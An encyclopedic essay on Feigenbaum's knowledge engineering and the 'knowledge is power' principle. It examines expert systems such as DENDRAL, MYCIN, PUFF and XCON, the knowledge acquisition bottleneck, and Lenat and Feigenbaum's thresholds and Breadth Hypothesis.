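# Knowledge engineering and the "knowledge is power" principle in artificial intelligence

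## What Feigenbaum meant by knowledge engineering

Knowledge engineering means drawing out what specialists know about their field, putting it into a form a computer can use, and building programs that apply it. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford University, named the practice. He set out its aims and methods in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977), a lecture for that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and illustrated them with programs from his research group. Such programs, which perform specialists' tasks such as diagnosing an infection or choosing the parts of a computer, became common under the name "expert systems". Feigenbaum held that they owed their performance mainly to the knowledge they contained and much less to their method of reasoning, a view summed up in the slogan "knowledge is power".

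### General methods and separate knowledge

Many AI researchers of the late 1950s and 1960s hoped to find methods general enough to work on any problem. The best-known attempt, the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for a step that would reduce the difference. Such programs search through a set of candidate solutions, called the search space. This space is usually far too large to search completely, so the programs rely on heuristics, which are rules of good guessing that usually help but guarantee nothing.

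*Knowledge Engineering* (1984), by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, who both worked with Feigenbaum at Stanford, notes that programmers could often be their own experts in games, puzzles and mathematics. They wrote the knowledge a program needed straight into its code. Buchanan and Shortliffe give an example from the earliest version of DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. To supply the atomic weight of carbon, its code returned 12 when it received the letter C, and adding any new element or isotope meant rewriting the code. The team later moved such facts into stored lists that the code looked up, which made adding an element trivial.

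Expert systems apply this separation to the whole program. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about the subject, with each rule in the form "if this situation, then this conclusion or action". The inference engine is the general procedure that applies the knowledge base to a case. In MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis, the engine worked backwards from something it had to establish, such as the identity of an organism. It found the rules that could establish it and checked their conditions. If a condition was unknown, the engine looked for rules that would settle it or asked the doctor. This procedure contains nothing specific to bacteria, so an engineer could remove the rules on infection and use the rest of the program for another subject.

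### The name and the definition

In the mid-1960s John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called the field "applied epistemology", after the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. When Feigenbaum first described DENDRAL to the British researcher Donald Michie in 1968, Michie called it "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum thought the phrase clever but unpronounceable and simplified it to "knowledge engineering".

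In the lecture, Feigenbaum defined the knowledge engineer as someone who practises the art of applying the principles and tools of AI research to difficult problems that require experts' knowledge. The technical issues are how to acquire that knowledge, how to represent it, and how to use it to construct and explain a line of reasoning. Feigenbaum chose the word "art" deliberately, in the dictionary sense of skilled workmanship, and wrote that the young field was still more art than science.

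The definition assumes two people, an expert and an engineer, because Feigenbaum thought the expert could not simply write the knowledge down. Most expertise, he wrote, is heuristic knowledge drawn from experience and good practice, which is uncertain and has few hard facts behind it. Much of it is also private, because the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", not because he hides it. Feigenbaum pointed to the doctorate and the medical internship, which he called guild-like apprenticeships, as signs that what masters know is missing from their textbooks. A second person could still uncover this private knowledge by painstakingly analyzing how the expert handles a large number of very specific problems.

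Later projects support his main point. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, reviewed several working systems, including Pride, which Xerox built to help engineers design the paper paths inside copiers. Before writing any code, the Pride team produced a design document of over 20 closely typed pages, with over 100 pages of appendices. The knowledge engineers then tried to solve new design problems by following the document exactly, which revealed knowledge that the experts had been using without mentioning it.

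Bobrow and colleagues argue that an engineer cannot just "extract" knowledge from an expert. The engineer has to structure it to cover the whole range of expected cases and work out where it stops applying. They also want experts who can articulate what they are doing, which seems to conflict with the idea that experts cannot say how they perform. The two positions are compatible if experts can explain a decision on a particular case much better than they can state a general rule, and the engineers in these projects did question them about particular cases.

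### How the engineer works

According to Buchanan and Shortliffe, the first and most difficult task for the engineer, who knows far less about the subject than the expert, is to help the expert name the relevant concepts and lay out how they relate. Even the expert's vocabulary can be an obstacle, because the words used to explain a field to a novice are probably too imprecise for solving problems in it.

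While this goes on, the engineer looks for an existing program or technique that suits the task. Feigenbaum wrote that she uses a tool if it fits or nearly fits, and makes a new one if none does. He called the engineer "she" in deference to his favourite knowledge engineer. She builds early versions of the program and keeps adding knowledge, and she redesigns when the amount of knowledge makes the tool break or slow down intolerably.

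Once the concepts are in place, rules accumulate quickly, and the work follows a cycle that Buchanan and Shortliffe describe from MYCIN. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change. The engineer makes the changes and reruns old cases to check that the system still solves correctly those it solved before. If not, the two discuss the problem and start again. If so, the expert tries new cases until one fails, and then they start again. They stop when a substantial number of new cases has run without problems.

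Writing a single rule could be simple. In the 1974 version of MYCIN, the engineer typed the conditions in near-English, for instance that the organism was a gram-negative rod and came from the blood. The engineer then typed the conclusion, that the organism was probably a bacteroides, and rated its certainty as 9 on a scale of 1 to 10. The program displayed its translation of the rule for approval. Fitting the new rule in with the others was harder. The Stanford team had assumed that rules were independent enough for an expert to write one without looking at the rest, but had to qualify that assumption. Some experts wanted to see similar rules first, mostly because they could judge how much certainty a piece of evidence deserved only by comparing it with other evidence.

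### PUFF

Feigenbaum opened the lecture with PUFF, a new program his group had built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. In the centre's lung laboratory, a patient breathes in and out through a tube while instruments measure the volumes and rates of flow. A specialist then uses the measurements to decide whether the lungs are normal, whether any disease restricts their volume or obstructs the airways, how severe it is, and what type it is likely to be. PUFF did the specialist's task using the measurements and a few items in the patient's record, such as age and years of smoking, and printed a diagnosis in the usual form of a medical summary.

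One of its rules concerns emphysema and has four conditions. The patient must have at least mild obstruction of the airways and at least mild impairment in the passage of gas into the blood. The total capacity of the lungs must be at least 110 percent of the predicted value, and the share of that capacity left in the lungs after breathing out must exceed its predicted value by at least 10 points. If all four conditions hold, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.9 out of 1, that the obstructive disease is emphysema.

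PUFF had 55 such rules. Feigenbaum wrote that no medical textbook of the time recorded them. The engineers drew them from a lung specialist at the centre, using 100 cases they had chosen to span the different diseases. As each rule emerged, they added it to the program and ran more cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when the program reached wrong diagnoses that followed logically from rules he had approved. The team used MYCIN, with its medical rules removed, as the inference engine.

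The team then ran PUFF on 150 cases that had not been used to write its rules, and compared its readings with an expert's. Agreement ranged from about 90 to 100 percent, depending on the disease and on whether a match required the same degree of severity or allowed a difference of one degree. All this had taken less than 50 hours of the expert's time and less than 10 person-weeks of engineering.

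Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) describe a later test in *PUFF*. The team revised the rules on 107 cases until the collaborating specialist was satisfied, then froze the program and gave it 144 new cases. That specialist and a physician from another medical centre read the same cases separately. Readings within one degree of severity counted as agreement, but "normal" and "mild" counted as a disagreement. PUFF agreed with the outside physician 89 percent of the time and with its own specialist 96 percent, which was more often than the two doctors agreed with each other (92 percent). For example, PUFF found poor passage of gas into the blood in 52 patients, its specialist in 53, and the outside physician in only 35.

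PUFF had therefore adopted one expert's habits of judgement, including any that other experts might not share. Both tests measured agreement between interpretations of the same numbers, not patient outcomes, so they give no evidence about whether treatment improved or which doctor was right when the two disagreed.

From 1979 the laboratory used a version of the program, rewritten for the hospital's own computer, on about ten patients a day. According to Aikins and colleagues, doctors accepted about 85 percent of its reports unchanged. Most of the others needed only a remark comparing the results with an earlier visit, which the designers had not provided for. The researchers considered the problem especially suitable because the subject was narrow, the data were reliable and already in a computer, and a correct reading required little knowledge from outside the laboratory.

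### Why the program had to explain itself

Feigenbaum required any such program to explain its line of reasoning, meaning the chain of steps from the data to the conclusion. He wanted specialists in the subject to be able to follow it.

MYCIN and TEIRESIAS, a companion program that Randall Davis wrote for his doctorate, show how this worked in practice. In one consultation that Feigenbaum reproduced, the doctor had to tell MYCIN whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, but could type "why" instead of answering. The reply was that the answer would help determine the category of the organism. It listed what the program had already established, which was that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If, in addition, the patient had caught the infection outside hospital, there was strongly suggestive evidence, weighted 0.8, that the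 organism belonged to the enterobacteria, a large family of gut bacteria. The reply ended with the number of this rule. The doctor then asked how the program had established that the organism could live with or without oxygen, and got the rule behind that as well.

Feigenbaum gave several reasons for going to this trouble, and the most practical was that it made the program's rules easier to correct. TEIRESIAS was designed for cases where an expert disagreed with a diagnosis. It took the expert back through the reasoning to the step that had gone wrong, helped to correct the rule or add a missing one, and ran the case again. An expert who saw only the final diagnosis would have had little idea which rule was wrong. The infectious-disease specialists never used all of TEIRESIAS routinely, though Buchanan and Shortliffe say that much of it went into later Stanford software.

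Feigenbaum also thought users would reject a program that could not explain its advice. Without explanations, he asserted, doctors' acceptance of MYCIN "would have been nil". Stanford was still preparing MYCIN for clinical evaluation at the time, so he had no record of clinical use to support this claim. The evidence from PUFF is mixed. Users could not ask the version the hospital adopted for its reasons, but it printed its findings alongside the diagnosis. Aikins and colleagues credit these written reasons with helping the staff trust the correct diagnoses and catch the wrong ones. They give as much credit to the program's accuracy, the time it saved and how little it disturbed the laboratory's routine.

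Feigenbaum's last reason was control. If a program cannot explain its activity, he wrote, "the question arises of who is in control." He called this an engineering issue that had already come up in medical and military applications, and added that there might even be a moral duty to give accurate explanations to people with almost no intuition about how the programs worked. He also wanted users to be able to step in, for instance when a real case prompted an insight that was missing from the rules.

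However, these explanations showed only which rules the program had used. Bobrow and colleagues point out that MYCIN contained no model of the body or of how diseases cause symptoms. A doctor who wanted to know why catching an infection in hospital matters for identifying the organism would therefore have had to ask the expert who supplied the rule.

### Programming and psychology

Feigenbaum placed his work on a scale of how much a user has to tell a computer. At one end, the user specifies every step of the job. At the other, the user says only what is wanted, perhaps vaguely and with mistakes, and the program uses its knowledge of the subject to fill in the rest. Ordinary programming languages had been moving away from step-by-step instruction for years, and he saw AI as research near the other end of the scale.

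Bobrow and colleagues use a payroll program to distinguish knowledge engineering from ordinary programming. The program embodies knowledge of tax law, but its programmers have fixed in advance how it will use that knowledge. Someone would have to recode it before it could advise an employee on the effect of two more deductions. If the tax rules were in an explicit knowledge base, the same rules could be used both to calculate pay and to give advice. Much of conventional software practice also aims at making a program match its specification, whereas the hard part of building an expert system is finding out what the specification should be. Still, the difference is easy to exaggerate. Teknowledge, a company that sold expert systems, used to close its presentations with the line that knowledge engineering is more than software engineering, and by 1986 it had added "(But not much more.)" below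 it.

Feigenbaum also distinguished his work from psychology. He divided AI researchers into those who wanted to build intelligent programs and those who wanted valid models of human thought, and he placed himself in the first group. Newell and Simon had used rules of a similar form as a theory of how people think, but Feigenbaum said that his rules were related to theirs only historically. A rule in PUFF or MYCIN had to be a piece of knowledge that made sense to a specialist on its own, but it did not have to correspond to anything in the specialist's mind. The success of such a program is therefore not evidence that doctors reason by working backwards through rules.

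### The acquisition bottleneck

If a program's ability comes from its knowledge, then how fast people can build such programs is limited by how fast they can put knowledge in, a problem known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Buchanan and Shortliffe trace the Stanford group's awareness of it to a 1970 DENDRAL paper. In the 1977 lecture, Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition "the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use. He also listed a shortage of trained knowledge engineers among the field's difficulties.

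PUFF's 10 weeks understate the bottleneck, because PUFF was a favourable case and the 10 weeks were only the start. The hospital's version eventually grew to 400 rules, and changing one rule sometimes unexpectedly altered the effect of others.

The Digital Equipment Corporation's experience is a better guide to how much work a large system takes. In 1978 the computer manufacturer and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon University began work on R1, later called XCON, which checked customers' orders for computers and worked out how the parts should fit together. The 1980 prototype had about 750 rules. Bobrow and colleagues report that turning it into a finished product took over 50 person-years and brought the total to about 3,500 rules. That is roughly a week of work for each added rule, compared with less than a fifth of a week in PUFF. The comparison is rough because the XCON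 figure includes rebuilding the software to make it faster.

About half of the new rules refined what the program already did. The other half were needed because the task had grown to include new types of computer and new duties such as laying out cables. Acquiring knowledge on this scale has no natural end, because the subject keeps changing. XCON was worth the money. It handled over 97 percent of the orders for one line of machines, and the reviewers heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. Even so, the company almost cancelled the project three times, partly because people expected an "expert" system to be expert at once.

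Knowledge engineering is expensive partly because it takes time from the people who know most, whom an organisation is least willing to spare. Relying on only one expert is also risky. Schlumberger, an oil-services company, built a program to interpret borehole measurements and learned late in the work that the expert behind the first knowledge base had a very different style from several others in the field. Bobrow and colleagues therefore advise bringing in several experts early, which takes even more of experts' time.

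Their advice on choosing a problem follows from these costs. A suitable task takes an expert an hour or two. Shorter tasks may not be worth automating, and longer ones usually need more knowledge than anyone can collect. The task should also be routine enough to supply plenty of test cases. Builders should avoid problems that depend mostly on common sense, which Bobrow and colleagues called "a tar pit".

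## The claim that knowledge counts for more than reasoning method

Between 1971 and 1987, Feigenbaum and his collaborators published several increasingly strong versions of the claim that a program's knowledge matters more than its method of reasoning.

### From a hypothesis to a principle

The earliest version of this claim came out of the DENDRAL project. In *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1971), Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg described the view that general problem-solvers are "too weak" to be the foundation of a program that has to perform well. On this view, even people solve problems poorly outside their own specialty, so a system that handles many fields has to be a set of specialists with a "big switch" for choosing among them. The three did not fully accept this view. In DENDRAL, specialised rules guided a general procedure, which worked alone when no specialised rules applied.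 Even so, Feigenbaum later identified the paper, in a note for Stanford's archive, as the first publication of the generalisation that knowledge is power.

In the 1977 lecture, Feigenbaum quoted the passage as his group's answer to the question but left out the compromise that followed it. He wrote that a program's power is "primarily a consequence of the specialist's knowledge" and "only very secondarily" a matter of how general and powerful its inference method is. He summarized this as "in the knowledge is the power". He still called it a hypothesis, though he said all later evidence had confirmed it.

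By 1987 the claim had become the Knowledge Principle. Douglas Lenat, of the Texas research consortium MCC, and Feigenbaum stated it in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*: a system "exhibits intelligent understanding and action at a high level of competence primarily ...". Their definition of knowledge covered "the concepts, facts, representations, methods, models, metaphors, and heuristics" of the field in question.

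Lenat and Feigenbaum also proposed a bolder hypothesis, "Knowledge is All There Is": "No sophisticated, as-yet-unknown control structure is required for intelligent behavior." A control structure is the part of a program that decides what to do next. They argued that researchers already understood deduction, induction, analogy and other reasoning strategies well enough that the bottleneck was a lack of knowledge. A program could apply one of these strategies for a while, then switch when other knowledge indicated that it should.

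These statements differ considerably in strength. The weakest is that a program needs knowledge of its subject, which hardly anyone disputed. Lenat and Feigenbaum presented their principle as a break with a prevailing view that a program's power comes from its reasoning, and cited the Advice Taker, which John McCarthy proposed in 1958, as an example of that view. But the Advice Taker was a plan for a program that people could improve by telling it facts. In *DENDRAL*, a retrospective on the program they built, Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) say they had followed McCarthy's advice without noticing when they kept knowledge where people could easily change it. McCarthy thought that AI researchers had always accepted the need for domain-specific knowledge, and that Lenat and Feigenbaum must mean something stronger.

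The claims worth arguing about are therefore that knowledge contributes more to performance than reasoning method does, and that AI needed no new reasoning methods.

### How DENDRAL found a structure

DENDRAL supplied the original evidence. A chemist may know an unknown compound's formula, which gives the number of atoms of each element, but not which atoms are bonded to which. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules with a beam of electrons and records the masses and quantities of the fragments, which are clues to the structure. DENDRAL took these measurements and proposed structures in three stages, which its builders called plan, generate and test.

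The planning stage looked for patterns in the measurements that point to a particular group of atoms. One of its rules identified ketones, in which a carbon atom with a double bond to oxygen sits between two other groups. The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 28, and the molecule tends to break on either side of them. Each break can leave a fragment that includes the pair, so the masses of the two fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. The rule required two peaks whose masses had that sum, at least one of them high, and a high peak 28 units below each. If the data met these conditions, the program then treated the carbon and oxygen as a single unit, which left far fewer ways to assemble the molecule.

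The generator then listed every structure the plan allowed, each exactly once. Finally, the testing stage used a general theory of how molecules break up to predict each candidate's mass spectrum, and ranked the candidates by how well the predictions matched the real measurements.

The general parts of the program could sometimes identify a molecule's structure without the planner. For the amino acid threonine, Feigenbaum and colleagues report 1,758 possible structures. Rules about which molecules are stable reduced these to 238, a very crude theory of fragmentation reduced them to 2, and the test ranked the correct one first. For leucine, which had about 10,000 possible structures, 288 candidates reached the test and the correct one only tied for second. The approach failed on larger problems because the generator produced too many candidates and the test was too slow to check them.

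Specialised planning rules solved this problem. For a family of nitrogen compounds called amines, the team estimated that the specialised methods ran up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones. However, the program already contained much of the chemistry in the new rules. The testing stage used the theory of fragmentation as "first principles", and the team turned this theory into "cookbook recipes" that the planner could apply before the search began. They also wrote a program that derived such recipes from the theory automatically. A large part of the gain therefore came from using the same theory earlier and in a more convenient form.

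### The count for one amine

Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrated how knowledge narrows a search by listing how many candidate structures remained for one amine, C20H43N, as DENDRAL used more sources of information.

| Source of information added | Candidates left | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Topology (the limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | |
| Valence (how many bonds each atom can form) | 14,715,814 | 2.9 |
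| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 | 1.07 million |

The 1977 lecture evidently uses the same example but gives the formula as C20H45N. That must be a slip, because an amine with 20 carbon atoms and no rings or double bonds has 2 × 20 + 3 = 43 hydrogen atoms. The 1971 paper lists an amine of this size with three of the same counts, except that the valence figure differs by one structure. In this amine, a straight chain of 18 carbon atoms and two methyl groups (each a carbon atom with three hydrogens) are attached to the nitrogen atom.

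Almost all of the reduction comes at the last step, which added new measurements as well as new rules. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) uses magnetic fields to detect particular arrangements of atoms inside a molecule, and here it revealed the number of methyl groups. That number is needed to apply a simple rule, which relies on the fact that every loose end of a carbon chain in such a molecule is a methyl group. If two methyl groups are on the nitrogen and there is only one other, the chain has no branches, and only one structure is left.

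The mass spectrum alone had left more than a million candidates. Feigenbaum and colleagues did not attribute this to a gap in the program's expertise, since human experts with the same data did no better and perhaps worse. The fall from a million candidates to one therefore measures the combined value of the new data and the rules for interpreting them, and does not measure the value of knowledge separately. The factors also depend on the order of the steps. If the NMR data had come before the mass spectrum, they would have removed most of the candidates listed in the table as eliminated by mass-spectrum rules.

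### The argument from human experts

Human expertise provides another argument for the principle. According to the 1971 paper, a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or in reading mass spectra. If general reasoning ability were the main source of expert performance, someone who excelled in one field should do well in others. Since expertise transfers so little, the main source must be specific to the field.

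Feigenbaum and colleagues offered this as an observation and gave no measurements of transfer. Even if they are right, what is specific could be a body of facts or a practised method, and they credited the specialist with both. The argument also concerns people, who can consider only a few alternatives at a time and so must rely on what they have already learned. A computer can examine millions of alternatives and may not need to work the same way.

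The history of automated theorem proving is more direct evidence because it concerns programs. In *The Knowledge Level*, Newell (1981) recalls the excitement over resolution, a single uniform procedure for proving theorems in logic that Alan Robinson published in 1965. Many researchers believed they now had a general-purpose reasoning engine. Within about five years, it was clear that resolution could not prove theorems that people find hard or handle other problems, such as planning a robot's actions. This failure counted strongly against the idea that solving problems depends mainly on having a powerful general method.

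### The argument from simple inference engines

The successful programs reasoned in very simple ways. MYCIN only worked backwards through its rules, while R1, which configured computers, worked forwards, applying whatever rules fitted the facts it had. Feigenbaum described MYCIN's way of combining uncertain evidence as ad hoc but simple. If such simple reasoning was enough for expert performance, a program's quality must depend mostly on its knowledge base. PUFF, which used MYCIN's inference engine with different rules, fits this explanation well.

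The lecture's evidence of MYCIN's performance came from a preliminary evaluation outside the clinic. A panel of experts rated the program on several aspects of each case, such as whether it had identified the organism. In 90 percent of cases, a majority of the judges said its decisions were the same as theirs or as good. This is a good result for a simple engine, but specialists often disagree, as the two doctors in the PUFF study did, and the lecture has no figure for how often the judges would have approved of each other's decisions. The panel also judged only one engine with one set of rules, so the evaluation can't be used to measure how much a better engine would have added.

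These examples were also selected to some extent, because knowledge engineers looked for narrow tasks with reliable data, where a simple engine had a good chance of being enough. Lindsay and colleagues write that specific knowledge "will suffice with even a simple inference method", but they concede that DENDRAL's success while more general systems were failing does not settle which approach is better.

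DENDRAL's method was complex because its generator had to list every possible structure without repeating any, which was particularly difficult for molecules that contain rings. The team needed a complicated algorithm and a mathematical proof that it was correct, and the program's scope increased greatly once it could handle rings. Chemists could also run the generator without the planner, typing in whatever they already knew about a molecule. Feigenbaum reported that no human could match it at this task. When the full program had to interpret instrument data, it rivalled experts only in the few chemical families for which it had specialists' knowledge. DENDRAL is therefore good evidence that expert interpretation needs expert knowledge, but some of its success came from an exceptionally good method.

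### The argument from exponential growth

The most general argument is that knowledge shrinks a search by a factor that grows with the problem, whereas faster hardware speeds it up by a constant factor. Suppose that solving a problem takes *n* decisions with 10 options each, so that there are 10ⁿ combinations. A computer that is a million times faster can handle only six more decisions in the same time. Suppose instead that an expert's knowledge rules out seven of the ten options each time, which leaves 3ⁿ combinations. For 10 decisions, that is 59,049 instead of 10 billion. For 20 decisions, it is about 3.5 billion instead of 100 billion billion.

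Lenat and Feigenbaum were right to claim only that knowledge "may chip at the exponent". Knowledge lowers the exponent only if it removes a growing share of the candidates as problems get larger, and in one case from the 1971 results it did not. For amines with the nitrogen at the end of a straight carbon chain, the number of possible structures rises from 4 for three carbon atoms to 7,639 for twelve. The rules for mass spectra cut the list by a factor of 4 for the smallest molecule and about 6 for the largest, leaving 1 and 1,238 candidates. This is not much better than a constant factor. The program got down to a single candidate at every size only when it also had the number of methyl groups from NMR.

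The results for ketones were much better. The number of possible structures rose from 11 to 1,936, but an earlier version of the planner never left more than 7 of them. The extent to which knowledge slows the growth of a search therefore depends on the problem and on how informative the available data are.

Lenat and Feigenbaum also compared knowledge with hardware. To speed up a blind search of DENDRAL's 43 million structures by the same factor, one might build a machine with 43 million processors, perhaps by 1995, whereas in 1965 one could already ask the chemists who routinely solved such problems. The comparison overstates what the hardware could do, because a machine that examined every structure at once would still need a theory of fragmentation to determine which of them fitted the data.

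They allowed an exception for tasks with a fixed standard of performance, such as beating every human at chess or understanding speech as fast as people talk. For these tasks, a large enough constant factor "really could solve the problem" without their principle. This happened in chess when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, mainly by searching very fast, although it also contained a good deal of chess knowledge.

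The exception covers many practical tasks, including most of those that expert systems performed, because a hospital or a factory needs a program that meets a fixed standard, not one that improves forever. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that people will want to attack harder and harder problems, for which exponential growth is a greater obstacle. That is a reason to expect that speed alone will eventually stop being enough, but we cannot use it to predict when this will happen for any particular task.

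### Whether a method is itself knowledge

All these arguments treat knowledge and method as separate, but the Knowledge Principle lists "methods" as a kind of knowledge. The "Knowledge is All There Is" hypothesis goes further with the claim that "control strategies are knowledge". If so, any improvement in reasoning is an improvement in knowledge, so no experiment could count against the hypothesis.

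Lenat and Feigenbaum defended this distinction by arguing that a program that searches for a solution needs a search method. It must either have that method already or find it by further search, and this chain has to end in something already known. But the argument shows only that every program starts with something built in. It gives no reason to think that facts about bacteria or molecules matter more than a good search procedure.

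Newell instead proposed describing a system at the "knowledge level", using only its goals, its possible actions and what it knows. We then predict its behaviour by assuming that it will choose an action if it knows the action will lead to one of its goals. Knowledge is whatever we have to attribute to the system for such predictions to work. The data structures and procedures inside the system belong to a lower level, which Newell called the symbol level.

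On this definition, a system that contains a set of axioms knows everything that follows from them. Newell admitted that this is often a poor approximation, as with a person who has had only a few minutes to study the axioms. In chess, for example, the rules determine the best move in every position, so a program that contains only the rules "knows" how to play perfectly. But it lacks a way to work out that move in the time available. Newell therefore distinguished the knowledge that a problem requires from the processing that brings this knowledge to bear "in real time and real space".

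Newell thought that research could contribute to either knowledge or reasoning method. MYCIN's main contribution was to capture what medical experts know. Its reasoning method was already well understood and contributed much less. Hans Berliner's backgammon program scored positions by combining several formulas, and its scores jumped abruptly where one formula gave way to another. Berliner found a way to reduce these jumps, which radically improved the program but, according to Newell, added nothing to what anyone knew about backgammon. The claim that performance comes mainly from knowledge therefore cannot hold for every improvement to every program. Lenat and Feigenbaum could reply that Berliner's technique was itself knowledge, but then their principle would no longer help a researcher decide whether to interview backgammon players or work on the program's procedures.

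The choice of definition also affects whether DENDRAL supports the Knowledge Principle. To the extent that its amine rules ran faster because they restated a theory the program already contained, the gain was an improvement in processing under Newell's definition. That gain supports the principle only if restating a theory in a more convenient form counts as adding knowledge.

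## Thresholds and breadth in the 1987 paper with Lenat

The Knowledge Principle does not specify how much a program has to know or what should happen when a case falls outside its knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum addressed both questions in the rest of their 1987 paper and proposed how researchers should test the answers.

### How performance rises with knowledge

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a curve of a program's performance on one task against the amount of knowledge it contains, and marked three thresholds on the curve. The Well-Formedness Threshold is the minimum knowledge needed to formulate the task. A program for configuring computers, for example, needs a way to represent the parts and the places they can go.

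The Competence Threshold is the level of a typical practitioner. Below it, each new piece of knowledge improves performance more than the last. Above it, new knowledge mostly concerns rare cases, so each piece helps less. At the Total Expert Threshold, the program handles nearly all the rare cases too, and more knowledge helps even less. Lenat and Feigenbaum placed human experts and most expert systems of the time between the two thresholds. They thought that knowing more and searching harder are about equally worthwhile in that range, since otherwise ordinary practitioners would already have acquired the extra knowledge.

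Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful tasks are narrow enough for a program to reach competence with 50 to 1,000 rules, and that about the same number again would take it much of the way to total expertise. This, they argued, explained why the Knowledge Principle worked so often in practice. A team could write that many rules, and experts could supply most of them by correcting the program's mistakes.

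The paper gives no measurements for the curve, so its shape rests on argument. The steepening part makes sense if pieces of knowledge work only in combination. Suppose a typical case requires five pieces. A program with a random half of the relevant knowledge has all five only 3 percent of the time, while one with a random 90 percent has them 59 percent of the time. Lenat and Feigenbaum give a more extreme example, in which added knowledge makes an NP-complete problem solvable by a fast method. No known method stays fast on all large cases of such a problem, but knowledge can restrict the problem to an easier special case that has one. But if each rule works independently and the engineer writes the most widely useful ones first, every rule adds less than the one before it, and the curve flattens from the start.

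The rule counts of working systems fit the estimate only loosely. PUFF performed well with 55 rules but grew to 400. XCON's prototype had 750 rules, and Digital added nearly twice that many to refine what it already did, although the prototype may not yet have reached competence.

In a later study, *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton came closer to measuring part of the curve. They analysed records from GARVAN-ES1, an expert system in Sydney that interpreted thyroid tests using about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. They used a program to derive rule sets of different sizes from the records and plotted errors against size. Larger sets fitted the records better, but errors on new cases and on the original ones stopped falling at about the same rule-set size. The plot covers only sets that were at least 95 percent accurate, so it gives evidence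 that the curve flattens but none about the steep part.

The study also exposed a problem with the horizontal axis, because the number of rules is a poor measure of how much a system knows. To classify the same 9,514 cases, an expert wrote 550 rules in a simplified format, while the program derived 174. The expert's rules had fewer conditions each, but they still had more in total, 731 compared with the program's 478.

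A given set of rules also became less accurate over time. Gaines and Compton divided ten years of records into eight successive batches. Rules derived from the first batch were wrong on about 4 percent of the second and 14 percent of the fifth, partly because the hospital had changed its procedures. A system at the Total Expert Threshold would have to keep learning to stay there.

### Why rules should be explicit

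Builders can't be sure in advance how a program will use a piece of knowledge or what they will later need to add. Lenat and Feigenbaum therefore proposed the Explicit Knowledge Principle, which holds that much of an intelligent system's knowledge must be represented explicitly, even if the system also keeps faster, compiled versions. Other parts of the program can then inspect a rule as an object. TEIRESIAS depended on this when it helped experts find and correct faulty rules in MYCIN. A program can also check a new rule against existing ones, look for analogies between rules, or generalise from several of them.

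Nilsson (1987), in *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to McCarthy's 1958 proposal, which recommended storing knowledge as sentences because a machine could use them for purposes its designer had not foreseen. McCarthy, however, did not think if-then rules were flexible enough for this. His example in *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of his essay *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, is the fact that colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain why there was none, but a rule usually captures such a fact only as a step in one particular procedure.

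Explicit rules can also be hard to change. GARVAN-ES1 became difficult to maintain because small changes interacted with other rules. Compton and Jansen attributed this to experts justifying their decisions rather than reporting how they reached them, since a justification is adequate only in its original context. Their remedy was to attach each new rule as an exception to the rule that had given the wrong answer, so that it could affect only cases that reached that point. According to Gaines and Compton, this raised the rate of adding rules from about two a day to ten an hour. Builders could make these corrections because the knowledge was stored explicitly, but how easily they could do so depended on how they organised the rules.

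### Brittleness and the Breadth Hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum described expert systems as operating on a high plateau of competence with a sheer drop at the edge. This sudden failure outside a program's knowledge is called brittleness. People's competence also has limits, but it is broader and declines more gradually because they can fall back on layers of more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar circuit can use general electronics, think of the current as water and look for a leak, switch the device off and on, or remember the last time a car engine failed.

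From this they derived the Breadth Hypothesis, which holds that intelligent performance in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge, drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields, or both. Much of the general knowledge is what they called consensus reality, the everyday facts that people assume everyone knows, such as that water flows downhill and that living things get diseases. Without such facts, a program for diagnosing skin diseases could diagnose measles in an old car with patches of rust. In *The Promise and Limitations of AI*, Lenat (2019) still illustrated brittleness with a skin-disease program, which asked whether there were more spots on the trunk than elsewhere and diagnosed measles with 92.71 percent confidence.

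The measles program was imaginary, but McCarthy gave an example from MYCIN in his essay. MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else for a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the course ended. McCarthy expected the doctor to know that the diarrhoea also needed treatment, so the user had to supply the knowledge that the program lacked.

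Lenat and Feigenbaum also drew evidence from language. In "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader cannot tell from grammar alone whether the speaker or the statue was flying, and has to know about statues, air travel and the size of this particular statue. They argued that researchers could add the facts needed for any given text, but the next page would require more. Ordinary news reports were also full of metaphors, as when a company "lost" a ruling in a legal "battle". McCarthy doubted that metaphor was the main difficulty, because it is often hard to tell a metaphor from an old word that has become a technical term.

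Another of their examples is a factory milling machine with a hole accidentally drilled through its base plate. Most people can work out that the machine will still do for a very large part but not for a small one that might fall through. A typical scheduling program cannot consider the plate, because it represents the machine at only one level of detail, chosen for efficiency. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that joining hundreds of expert systems would not solve this problem, because each system simplifies the world in its own way and connecting them would itself require something close to the whole of consensus reality.

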